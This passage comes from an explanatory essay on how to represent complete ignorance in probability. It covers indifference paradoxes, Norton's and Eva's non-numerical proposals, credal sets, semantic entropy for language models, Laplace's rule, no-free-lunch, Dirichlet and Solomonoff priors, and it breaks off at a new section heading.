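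This removes the contradiction, but it means we have more reason to believe one answer than another in at least one of the two comparisons, and we can't say what the reason is. Novack thinks White gives up a claim just as plausible as the principle of indifference, namely that a person who knows nothing relevant to a question has no more reason to believe one answer than another. Reasons the person can't know about don't help. Nobody would fault Sherlock Holmes for ignoring traces of DNA at a crime scene. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence fails.

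Novack keeps both symmetries and rejects transitivity. He borrows an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a witness has glimpsed a getaway car. The police show the witness two colour swatches that look identical, so the witness has no more reason to pick one than the other. The same is true of the second and third swatches, and of every later adjacent pair. But the first and the thousandth are plainly different colours, and the witness may have much more reason to pick the first.

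Keynes's countries don't shade into one another like this, so transitivity might still hold for them. Novack therefore adds a case with no such series. Someone is thinking of two claims, P and Q, and reveals only that they can't both be true but could both be false. Since we have no idea what P is, it seems fine to favor neither P nor its negation, and likewise for Q. If we express this as probabilities, P and Q each get 1/2, which leaves no probability for both being false. We can't solve this by calling one list of possibilities more natural, because we don't know what the possibilities are. Almost any claim has a rival of this kind, so learning that P has one is hardly a new reason to doubt it.

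Even if White is right, his reply doesn't help anyone who needs to assign a probability. It shows that our evidence can't support both 1/3 and 1/2 for France, but it doesn't show which of them the evidence supports, if either.

### Wine and water

Keynes's lists differ in length, which gives a possible reason to prefer one. *Ignorance and Indifference*, by the philosopher John Norton, removes that reason by adapting a puzzle from Richard von Mises in which both descriptions cover the same range. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and we know only that the ratio $x$ of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over $x$, the probability that $x$ is below 1 is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water, $1/x$, is also between 1/2 and 2. When $x$ is below 1, $1/x$ is above 1, so spreading probability evenly over $1/x$ gives the same event a probability of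 2/3.

If we swap the words "water" and "wine" and replace $x$ with $1/x$, the description of the problem does not change. So any reason to spread probability evenly over one ratio is an equally good reason to spread it evenly over the other.

This symmetry suggests that both ratios should have the same density, $p$. The two densities must also agree about the probability of each mixture. Together these requirements give

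$$p(1/x) = x^2\,p(x)$$

A flat density doesn't satisfy this equation, so Norton concludes that we shouldn't apply the principle of indifference to either ratio. A density proportional to $1/x$ does satisfy it:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{x \ln 4}$$

The probability that $x$ is below 1 is now 1/2, whichever ratio we use.

Other densities also pass, including one that spreads probability evenly over the fraction of the mixture that is wine, which runs from 1/3 to 2/3. The choice hardly matters here, because the probability of a ratio between 1 and 1.5 is 0.29 under the first density and 0.30 under the second. But if the ratio could be anything from 1/100 to 100, the probability of a ratio between 1 and 2 would be 0.08 under the first and 0.17 under the second.

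Jaynes's argument about two observers whose watches run at different speeds would single out $1/x$, but Norton thinks it relies on a weaker symmetry. If one observer measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the second figure will be 60 times the first, so exchanging the figures would change the problem, unlike exchanging wine and water. Jaynes has to make the extra, though plausible, assumption that this difference is too slight to matter.

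### Too many symmetries

The less we know, the more ways there are to redescribe a problem without changing it. Norton shows that these can conflict even when each is a perfect symmetry. Suppose we know only that some quantity $x$ is between 0 and 1. Here are two other ways to describe it:

$$x' = 1 - x \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = 1 - \sqrt{2x - x^2}$$

The second looks contrived, but like the first, it runs from 0 to 1 and gives back $x$ when applied twice. In both cases, swapping $x$ and $x'$ therefore leaves the description of the problem unchanged, so the density should also stay the same.

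Under the first redescription, $x$ is below 0.5 exactly when $x'$ is above 0.5, so the probability of being below 0.5 must equal the probability of being above 0.5. Under the second, $x$ is below 0.5 exactly when $x'$ is above 0.134, so the probability of being below 0.5 must also equal the probability of being above 0.134. Both equalities can hold only if the interval between 0.134 and 0.5 has zero probability. Starting from numbers other than 0.5 produces other intervals with zero probability, and together these cover the whole range, so no probability distribution can satisfy both symmetries.

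Jaynes had noticed the danger in 1973, when he wrote that the wine and water problem might be overdetermined, with "so many things are left unspecified that the invariance group is too large" for any solution. Norton notes that this admission is missing from Jaynes's last book, where Jaynes instead calls complete ignorance too vague to determine a prior. Norton considers this circular, because the only sign of vagueness is that Jaynes's own methods don't produce an answer.

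Jaynes has a point, though, because we rarely meet a number between 0 and 1 without knowing what it measures. If $x$ is a coin's chance of landing heads, we know that the square-root formula doesn't give the chance of anything in particular, so $x$ and $x'$ are no longer interchangeable. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton answers objections of this kind by taking away more knowledge until the symmetry returns. His result therefore has less force for a system that knows what its variables mean than for one that is totally ignorant.

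### One value for every claim

Norton concludes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. He gives the same value, $I$, to every claim that could be true or false, and reserves two other values for certainty and impossibility.

One way to reach this result is through Keynes's lists. Indifference gives France, Ireland and Great Britain the same value on the longer list, and France and the British Isles the same value on the shorter one. Since France is on both, all four must have the same value, $I$. The British Isles can have the same value as Ireland and Great Britain separately without contradiction, because $I$ isn't a probability and the values don't have to add up.

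Norton's other argument uses code books. We are expecting a coded message about two claims, "land" and "sea", and have two books for decoding it. Each code stands for a claim in one book and for its negation in the other. Code 6, for example, means "sea" in the first book and "not sea" in the second. We decide how strongly to believe what code 6 means in the first book, and then learn that the second book is the one in use. Norton argues that if we know nothing about the subject, the switch shouldn't change our degree of belief. We must therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally.

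By the same reasoning, "land and sea" has the same value as its negation, "not both". Norton then assumes that a claim is never less credible than another claim that implies it. Writing degrees of belief in brackets, we get

$$[\text{land and sea}] \le [\text{sea}] = [\text{not sea}] \le [\text{not both}] = [\text{land and sea}]$$

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so everything in it must be equal.

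The argument is less convincing for compound claims than for "sea" alone. "Land and sea" can be true in one way and "not both" in three, and someone might reasonably think this matters. Norton answers that such counts depend on the list. If we divide the range of each ratio in the wine puzzle into three equal parts, "$x$ is below 1" covers one part of the first range and two parts of the second. But "land and sea" implies "sea" on any list, and by White's standard this already makes "sea" more credible, whereas Norton requires only that it be no less credible.

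Norton argues that the value $I$ also applies to some physical systems that have several possible outcomes but no probabilities for them. For these systems, he says, the three values amount to "impossible", "possible" and "necessary", so giving a claim the value $I$ means calling it possible.

### Betting and updating with a single value

Eva objects that Norton's state leads to absurd bets. Eva's example involves cubes, but the countries work equally well. Suppose one ticket pays $1 million if the man is from Ireland, and another pays $1 million if he is from anywhere in the British Isles. Eva argues that someone who is equally confident in both claims would refuse to pay even a cent to exchange the first ticket for the second, although the second also wins if the man is from Great Britain and they have no evidence against that.

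A defender of Norton could rightly say that everyone should take the second ticket if the exchange is free, because it never pays less than the first. But that doesn't justify paying a cent for the exchange, since the cent is wasted if the man isn't from Great Britain. To pay it, a person has to give Great Britain some definite weight, and $I$ doesn't provide one.

Norton himself considers a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who believes each claim and its negation equally might accept an even bet on any claim. If exactly one of three outcomes must occur, even bets of $1 on all three will win $1 and lose $2, whatever happens. Norton replies that this person should refuse such bets, and that the mistake would be accepting them, not holding the beliefs. The reply is consistent, but it gives no guidance to someone who has to choose.

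Updating is just as difficult. Conclusive evidence still works, since learning that the man is from Ireland makes it certain that he is from the British Isles. But evidence that only favours Ireland has no effect, because Bayes' theorem multiplies numbers and $I$ isn't a number. Norton accepts that the state is resistant to Bayesian updating, so anyone who starts in it needs a different kind of belief before they can learn from ordinary evidence.

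### Declining to compare

Eva also gives up numbers, but he describes ignorance as an absence of comparisons. In his version, someone with no evidence about a list shouldn't compare their confidence in any two items, even to call it equal. Unlike equal confidence, this absence of comparison doesn't have to be transitive. A person can decline to compare France with either Ireland or the British Isles and still be more confident in the British Isles than in Ireland, so they may pay a cent for the better ticket.

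Eva adds the mild condition that if Q is at least as credible as P, then not-P is at least as credible as not-Q. He proves that complete ignorance then allows only one ranking, based purely on logic, in which Q is at least as credible as P exactly when P implies Q. To see why, suppose someone ranks Q at least as high as P although P doesn't imply Q. By the condition, they must rank not-P at least as high as not-Q, and they must rank not-Q at least as high as "P and not Q" because "P and not Q" implies not-Q. So they have compared not-P with "P and not Q". But those two claims and "P and Q" form one list, and someone with no evidence shouldn't compare items on the same list.

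This state has a problem similar to Norton's. Suppose the man could be from any of 200 countries. One ticket wins if he is from France, and another wins if he is from any of the other 199. Neither claim about where he is from implies the other, so a completely ignorant person makes no comparison between them. Yet the second ticket's extra ways of winning seem to matter, as in Wilcox's two urns. Eva could say that we know something about how people are spread across countries, but Norton could say the same about the tickets for Ireland and the British Isles.

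Eva's ranking does allow learning. After learning evidence E, a person ranks Q above P if they previously ranked "Q and E" above "P and E". In his version of Keynes's example, Sue is from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know that rugby is most popular in Ireland. At first we don't rank the countries against each other, but we are more confident that Sue is an Irish rugby fan than that she is a French one. When we learn that she likes rugby, we become more confident that she is Irish than that she is French.

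That initial comparison requires more than knowing how popular rugby is in each country. Suppose 60% of people in Ireland like it and 20% in France. If Sue were ten times as likely to be French as Irish, she would be more likely to be a French fan than an Irish one. Anyone who thinks she is more likely to be an Irish fan is therefore assuming that she is not much more likely to be French than Irish.

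The same point affects Eva's comparison with the vacuous set, which stays vacuous after most evidence. He considers an urn whose marbles are either all green or one-tenth green. Before a draw, he is more confident in "all green, and the draw is green" than in "one-tenth green, and the draw is green", so a green draw leads him to favour "all green". He claims that credal sets wouldn't allow this learning even with this confidence ranking built in, because the range for "all green" would still run from 0 to 1.

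This is a mistake, because the credal set supports as much learning as Eva's ranking does. If every member of the set satisfies the comparison, every member must give "all green" a probability above 1/11, and a green draw then raises that probability above 1/2. Both the set and the ranking start from a judgement that a completely ignorant person wouldn't make.

The vacuous set otherwise falls between the two proposals. It gives Ireland and the British Isles the same range, and Norton treats a lower probability of 0 with an upper probability of 1 as equivalent to his $I$. But no member of the set makes Ireland more probable than the British Isles. Norton counts this against credal sets, because the ordering reverses if we swap every claim with its negation. White and Eva would presumably count it in favour of credal sets. Paying a cent to switch tickets is worthwhile under every member that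 gives Great Britain a probability above one in 100 million, but not under a member that gives it 0. The set therefore permits the payment without requiring it.

### Wordings and meanings

Language models spread probability over strings of text, but users usually care about what the text means. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a probability of 25% each to "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". The distribution over strings is uniform, with an entropy of 2 bits. Three of the strings mean the same thing, so the distribution over meanings is 75% Canberra and 25% Sydney, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. It would therefore be a mistake to take the uniform distribution over strings as a sign of ignorance, because the model gives the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one.

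The opposite error is also possible. A model that is evenly divided between the two cities might give "Sydney" a probability of 1/2 and each of three wordings of "Canberra" 1/6. Someone who compared only the individual strings would think the model prefers Sydney.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings. The method samples several answers from a language model and uses a second model to group the answers that imply each other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and calculates their entropy.

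Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the rescaling discards the probability of any answers the method didn't sample. Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". These have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another, where each answer is half as likely. Rescaling gives George VI 0.625 and the other three groups 0.125 each in both scenarios, so semantic entropy is 1.55 bits either way, even though the unsampled answers have a total probability of 0.2 in the first scenario and 0.6 in the second.

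The evidential version uses a belief function to keep the missing probability. In the second scenario, George VI gets a mass of 0.25, while Elizabeth II and Edward VIII get 0.05 each. The vaguer answer "queen elizabeth" has a mass of 0.05, which goes to the pair of Elizabeth II and some other Elizabeth. The remaining 0.6 goes to the full set of possibilities, including "some other answer", because an unsampled string could be a new answer or a new wording of an old one. To get a single number, the method splits each mass evenly, as is usual, and takes the entropy of the result, which is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

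This final step again depends on the list of outcomes. The 0.6 is divided among five possibilities, so "some other answer" gets only 0.12. If the list named ten other monarchs instead, those ten would share about 0.43 and the entropy would rise to 3.41 bits, although the model's probabilities for its answers would be the same. The belief function itself avoids this problem because it leaves the 0.6 undivided.

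The measure still works fairly well in practice. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested it on ten open models, mostly from 2023, and four sets of questions, with five sampled answers per question. Across the 40 combinations, it beat each of seven other methods significantly more often than not, but the improvements were small. On trivia questions, it ranked a wrong answer from the smaller Llama 2 model as more uncertain than a right one 83.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for semantic entropy. For the same model, the total probability of the unsampled answers alone did slightly better than the full measure on two of the four question sets, so much of the benefit may come from including that probability.

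Two trivia questions show where this probability helps. Falcon 40B, a larger model, wrongly answered that Charles Dickens created Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. It correctly answered "albedo" to another question. Semantic entropy was 0 for both answers, but the evidential version was 0.47 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one, because the unsampled answers had a probability of about 0.20 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

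The method works less well for long answers. Even if the model would express the same idea every time, any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability is on text that wasn't sampled, and the model looks far more ignorant than it is.

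## Whether a system that starts from ignorance can learn

How we describe the outcomes can also determine whether a system learns from experience. Suppose a system will see ten bits and knows nothing about where they come from. Giving all 1,024 possible sequences the same probability seems like a natural way to express this ignorance. If the first nine bits are all 1s, only two sequences still fit, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. They were equally probable at the start and remain equally probable, so the probability that the tenth bit is 1 is still 1/2.

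We could instead give each possible number of 1s, from zero to ten, the same probability, 1/11, and divide it evenly among the sequences with that many 1s. Only one sequence has ten 1s, so it gets the full 1/11. Ten sequences have nine 1s, so the one that ends in 0 gets 1/110. After nine 1s, another 1 is therefore ten times as probable as a 0, so the tenth bit is 1 with probability 10/11.

Both priors are uniform, and both give the first bit an even chance. But a system with the equal-sequence prior never learns, while one with the equal-frequency prior learns quickly.

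### Laplace's rule and Carnap's measures

The figure of 10/11 comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the same predictions as the flat prior for the untested coin. After $r$ successes in $m$ trials, the probability of another success is

$$\frac{r+1}{m+2}$$

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the rule, that it also holds for drawing balls without replacement from an urn of any size, if every proportion of black balls is equally likely.

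The rule gives much less support to general laws than to predictions about the next case. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and the first nine drawn are black, the next is black with probability 10/11, but the probability that all 1,000 are black is only 10/1,001, or about 1%. The second probability approaches zero as the number of balls in the urn grows. Zabell reports that people saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

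In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared the equal-sequence and equal-frequency priors using an example of 101 objects that may or may not have some property. A state-description specifies which objects have the property, and a structure-description specifies only how many do. If all state-descriptions get equal weight, the last object has a 1/2 probability of having the property, whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. Carnap thought this amounted to a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations", and he chose equal weights for structure-descriptions instead.

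The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows why Carnap's choice allows learning. With four objects there are five structure-descriptions, one for each possible number of objects with the property, and each has probability 1/5. All four objects have the property in only one arrangement, so that arrangement gets the full 1/5. Exactly two objects have it in six arrangements, so each of those gets 1/30. Giving each number the same probability therefore makes uniform arrangements more probable than mixed ones.

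Carnap thought that only the consequences of a prior could justify choosing it. He had rejected the principle of indifference because it leads to contradictions, and he didn't defend his own choice by appealing to ignorance. His view of justification seems right, but it means he chose his prior because it allows learning.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning also gives equal weight to every possible arrangement. It concerns supervised learning, in which a system sees some inputs with their correct labels (the training data) and has to predict the labels of others. The theorem shows that if every possible way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight, every algorithm has the same average error on inputs that weren't in the training data.

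Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts from the previous days makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. All 128 such rules therefore have the same average error, 1/2, across the eight histories.

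Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the worst one does just as well when performance is averaged over all possible problems, as it is in the theorem.

But the average depends on the equal weights, which already rule out learning. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe that if every possible history of the sky's colour has equal weight, then even after 1,000 years of blue, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

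Giving every sequence equal weight is also a very strong claim about frequencies. For a run of 1,000 bits, it implies a probability of about 99.9% that between 450 and 550 of the bits will be 1s. The equal-frequency prior gives this only about 10%. The equal-sequence prior is exactly what a person would hold if they were certain that the bits came from a fair coin, so it doesn't represent ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who says that people with this prior are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

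Even then, algorithms are equal only if we score them by counting right and wrong answers. If they report probabilities and we use the Brier score, always reporting 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.5, while always being certain has an average penalty of 1. In the world the theorem describes, the best policy is to ignore the data and report a uniform distribution.

Wolpert says he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in them. He argues that it isn't enough to say the real world is different, because someone who prefers one algorithm still needs a reason to think the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody has to accept a probability distribution over all possible learning problems. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need such a distribution, which is that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some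 situation where another algorithm does well.

### A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens

With more than two outcomes, the usual priors are Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta family and its imaginary observations. If the prior gives outcome $j$ a weight of $a_j$, and the weights add up to $A$, then after outcome $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times in $n$ observations its probability is

$$\frac{n_j + a_j}{n + A}$$

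The flat Dirichlet prior treats every possible output distribution as equally likely. It gives each outcome a weight of 1, so it makes the same predictions as Carnap's equal weights on structure-descriptions.

Suppose a system has to learn how often each of 50,000 tokens occurs, and the first 1,000 tokens it sees are all the same. Under the flat prior, the probability that the next token is also the same is 1,001/51,000, or about 2%. If the prior instead has a total weight of 1, divided equally among the tokens, the probability is about 99.9%.

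| Prior | Total weight | Probability of a repeat after 1 token | After 1,000 identical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50,000 | 0.004% | 2.0% |
| Jeffreys | 25,000 | 0.006% | 3.8% |
| Total weight of 1 | 1 | 50% | 99.9% |

Before any data arrive, all three give each token a probability of 1/50,000. They differ in how they spread probability over the possible output distributions. With so many tokens, only a tiny fraction of those distributions give any token a large share, so the flat prior makes it almost certain that every token is rare. It gives odds of less than 1 in $10^{200}$ that even one token has a probability above 1%, although "the" makes up several per cent of ordinary English text. Under the flat prior, a token must appear nearly 50,000 times in a row before the probability that it comes next reaches 1/2.

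A total weight of 1 builds in the opposite assumption, that a few tokens probably account for nearly all the text. After seeing a single token, the system therefore assigns a probability of one half to the next token being the same, which is far too high for English.

The flat prior's answer also depends on how the possible outcomes are listed. If we record only whether each token is the repeated one or some other, there are two outcomes, and after the same 1,000 tokens the flat prior gives the repeated token a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. Carnap noticed that Laplace's rule can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose marbles can be red, blue or green, and the first three are red. Applying the rule to each colour separately gives red 4/5, blue 1/5 and green 1/5, which add up to more than 1. Carnap's measure avoids this by accounting for the number of categories, but its predictions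 then depend on the language used to classify the marbles.

It also requires a complete list of categories. Zabell (1991) points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that observers often don't know in advance how many types there are, as when a naturalist records new species.

Carnap later let the total weight vary, which changes how fast the predictions approach the observed frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him comparing the choice of such a method to replacing a saw or a car with one that works better. This makes sense for anyone who can test the alternatives, but a system with no data yet cannot.

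### Why the vacuous set doesn't learn

The vacuous set avoids all of these commitments, but it can't learn from the run of tokens. After 1,000 identical tokens, the probability of another still ranges from 0 to 1. In the ten-bit example, the probability that the tenth bit is 1 has the same range after nine 1s. One distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to nine 1s followed by a 0, and another assigns probability 1 to ten 1s. Both predict the first nine bits perfectly, so observing those bits rules out neither.

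The problem, which philosophers call belief inertia, also arises with just two hypotheses. Suppose a member of the set gives hypothesis $H$ a probability of $x$, and the evidence $E$ has probability $a$ if $H$ is true and $b$ if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(H \mid E) = \frac{a x}{a x + b(1-x)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both above 0, the result rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, so the updated set covers the whole range again. Removing 0 and 1 from the set hardly helps. Evidence that favours $H$ by 1,000 to 1 moves a member from one in a million to about one in a thousand, but other members started at one in a billion or lower and only reach about one in a million or lower.

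Walley accepted this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that vacuous models suit complete ignorance, which he called "a rather trivial state of uncertainty", but should not be expected to be much use in practice. Susanna Rinard concludes instead that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley's view is easier to accept for a philosopher describing ignorance than for an engineer, who needs a starting point from which a system can learn.

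Another suggestion is to remove members that gave the evidence a very low probability, much as Löhr and colleagues do with networks. This works well if each member models the bits as tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. With a threshold of a tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$ in their method), after nine 1s the remaining members give the next bit a probability of being 1 that ranges from 0.77 to 1. However, someone has to choose the threshold. The method also fails for the full vacuous set, because the member that gave probability 1 to nine 1s followed by a 0 passes any threshold. The learning comes mostly from the assumption of a fixed bias.

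### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996 Walley proposed a set that starts out vacuous about the next observation and still learns. His imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the total prior weight at some number $s$ but allows every way of dividing it among the outcomes. The lower probability of outcome $j$ comes from giving it almost none of the weight, and the upper probability from giving it almost all:

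$$\underline{P}(j) = \frac{n_j}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P}(j) = \frac{n_j + s}{n+s}$$

Before any data, the probability range is 0 to 1. After nine 1s in nine bits, with $s = 2$, it is 9/11 (about 0.82) to 1, which includes Laplace's 10/11. After 1,000 identical tokens, it is 0.998 to 1.

The formulas don't include the number of possible outcomes, so the range after 1,000 identical tokens is the same for a list of 50,000 tokens as for a list of two, provided $s$ stays the same. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) call the requirement that probabilities not depend on this number the embedding principle. They report Walley's proof that only vacuous probabilities for the next outcome can satisfy both this principle and symmetry between outcomes.

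This independence covers merging and splitting categories, but not every redescription. Suppose we call a bit "steady" if it is one of the first nine and is a 1, or if it is the tenth and is a 0. The nine 1s are then nine steady bits, and the model gives a probability of 0.82 to 1 that the tenth is steady too, and therefore a 0. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of example famous with the invented colour word "grue". Laplace's rule has the same weakness. To predict sensibly, we have to know which descriptions are worth counting.

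The model can learn because it is vacuous about single observations but not about several together. With $s = 2$, every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two bits will match. A fair coin would give 1/2, so using the model rules out certainty that the coin is fair. Walley and others therefore say that such sets represent near-ignorance.

The choice of $s$ determines how fast the range narrows. After nine 1s, the range is 0.90 to 1 if $s$ is 1, but 0.47 to 1 if $s$ is 10. Walley suggested setting $s$ to 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). These values give reasonable answers in many small examples, but knowing nothing is not a reason to choose them over other values.

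A value of $s$ can also be too low. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) uses a related model for equipment in which several parts can fail at once, and concludes that with $s = 2$ it learns too fast from categories with no recorded cases. Suppose engineers expect 1% of failures to be of some rare type. With $s = 2$, 18 failures of other types would cut this estimate to 0.1%. But if the original 1% was right, there was an 83% chance of seeing no rare failures among the 18, so the records are poor evidence for such a large reduction.

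### Observations that may be wrong

Piatti and colleagues found a more serious limit. They consider a medical test with known error rates, used to estimate what proportion of a population has a disease. If the test were perfect and 1,000 people in a row tested positive, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ would put the probability that the next person is ill between 0.998 and 1. But if healthy people sometimes test positive and ill people sometimes test negative, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many people are tested.

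This is because the set includes priors that make it almost certain that hardly anyone is ill. Under those priors, the 1,000 positive results were probably all false alarms. With a 1% false-positive rate, the probability of that many false alarms is $0.01^{1000}$, which is tiny but not zero. Some prior in the set is extreme enough to outweigh it. A perfect test never gives a false alarm, so even one positive result rules out a population in which nobody is ill.

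Any error rate above zero has this effect, even one in a billion, though a rate that small would make almost no difference with a single prior such as the flat one. Piatti and colleagues therefore doubt that near-ignorance can be used in real statistics, where nearly every observation could be mistaken. Training data for machine learning usually has the same problem, since some labels are wrong.

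They recommend starting from beliefs that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if this means giving up symmetry or the embedding principle. One way would be to require every prior in the set to give each outcome at least 1% of the weight. That would exclude the extreme priors and let the system learn about the disease. But the same limit couldn't apply to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because the minimum shares would add up to 500 times the available weight. The limit would therefore have to depend on the list of outcomes, and the model was meant to avoid that dependence.

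### Weighting by simplicity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that deliberately favours simple patterns. It uses a universal computer, one that can run any program, and gives a program that is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The weight of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer, and the asterisk stands for any further output. A short program can print 1s forever. A program that prints 1,000 or so 1s and then a 0 must also specify where to stop. This typically takes about ten more bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of about 1,000. After a long run of 1s, the prior therefore gives another 1 a high probability. Unlike Laplace's rule, it also gives some probability to the law that every bit will be a 1.

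Favouring simple patterns partly solves the problem of redescription. If a short program can translate one description into another, any pattern with a short program in one description has a fairly short program in the other. Relabelling the tenth bit, as in the example of steady bits, adds only the length of the relabelling instructions. The system can therefore learn the same patterns under either description, but it may start with different probabilities. A translation that takes ten bits can change a pattern's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which matters a great deal when there are few data.

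The choice of computer creates the same difficulty. Switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. If a computer had a very short built-in instruction for printing nine 1s and then 0s, the prior would favour a 0 as the tenth bit. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the choice can matter considerably for small problems, but say that the effect disappears with more than about 1,000 data points if the computer is a natural one. Requiring a natural computer rules out contrived ones like this, but deciding which computers are natural is much like deciding which list of outcomes is natural.

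No real system can use Solomonoff's prior exactly, because no program can compute it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that a wide class of computable methods must each miss some computable pattern. Such a pattern can arise when each bit in a sequence is the one to which the method assigns the lower probability.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for large enough problems, some algorithm has an average error below 1/2 under Solomonoff's prior. They call this result "extremely weak" because it gives no bound on how far below 1/2 the error is. They also show how a preference for simplicity can go wrong. Suppose the correct label for each four-bit input is its first bit, but the training data include only the eight inputs that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is to always answer 0, which is wrong for every remaining input.

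Wolpert objects that this approach assumes a particular prior rather than refuting the no-free-lunch theorem. He is right that the prior is an assumption, but so is giving all labellings equal weight, and under that assumption no evidence could help.

### How little a learner can assume

A system can treat all the possibilities for the next observation alike by assigning them equal probabilities or by giving each a probability range from 0 to 1. To learn, it also needs some assumption about how observations are related, which ignorance about the next observation doesn't determine.

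That view can be very weak, at least for simple patterns. Suppose a system gives 99% of its prior weight to the equal-sequence prior and 1% to the equal-frequency prior. The first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. After nine 1s, the probability of another 1 is 0.64, and after twenty it is 0.95. The system learns because a long run of 1s is much less probable under the equal-sequence prior than under the equal-frequency prior, so most of the weight soon shifts to the equal-frequency prior.

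If the bits really are random, the 1% raises the total log loss by at most 0.015 bits, however long the sequence is, because the mixture gives every sequence at least 99% of the probability that the equal-sequence prior gives it.

This mixture can learn only that 1s and 0s occur at different rates, not that they alternate. To learn alternation, it would have to give that pattern some weight too. Solomonoff's prior takes this idea to its limit by including every pattern that a program can produce. Someone still has to decide how to divide the weight, and patterns with less weight take more data to learn.

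Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning methods can be justified relative to a chosen model, an explicit set of hypotheses that the user supplies along with the data. The same standard seems right for a baseline of ignorance. Its designer can reasonably say that it makes assumptions weak enough for a modest amount of data to override, but not that it makes none.

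## Whether ignorance can be told apart from known chance

A system's first prediction doesn't show how easily data could change it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone with a flat prior over an untested coin's bias both give heads a probability of 0.5. They disagree, however, about the probability of getting heads on both of two tosses, which is 1/4 for the known fair coin and 1/3 under the flat prior.

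If the coin is fair, the first toss gives no information about the second, so the probability of two heads is 1/4. If the bias is unknown, the probability of two heads is $\theta^2$ for each possible value of $\theta$, and the average over a flat prior is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{3}$$

The untested coin is more likely to land the same way twice because both tosses share its unknown bias. The table also includes the trick coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

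| Coin | Heads | Two heads | Heads again after one head | Variance of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Untested, flat prior | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column follows from the two before it. If the second-order distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, then

$$P(\text{two heads}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = m^2 + v$$

If the coin's chance of heads were exactly $m$, the probability of two heads would be $m^2$, so any excess over $m^2$ is the variance of the chance of heads. The same subtraction works with more than two answers. The probability of getting answer $i$ and then answer $j$, minus the product of their separate probabilities, is the covariance of their chances.

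We can estimate the spread of a second-order distribution from pairs of outcomes, but we learn little about its shape. A prior that makes a coin's bias equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789 has the same variance as the flat prior and gives the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses. The two priors first differ at four tosses, where the probability of four heads is 0.200 under the flat prior and 0.194 under the two-point prior.

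Predictions about pairs also don't show whether a system has grounds for its assumptions. The equal-sequence prior gives two heads a probability of 1/4, even if the system has never seen the coin tossed. Jeffreys's prior gives 3/8. We need to observe pairs of outcomes to find out whether any of these figures is right.

### Training on pairs

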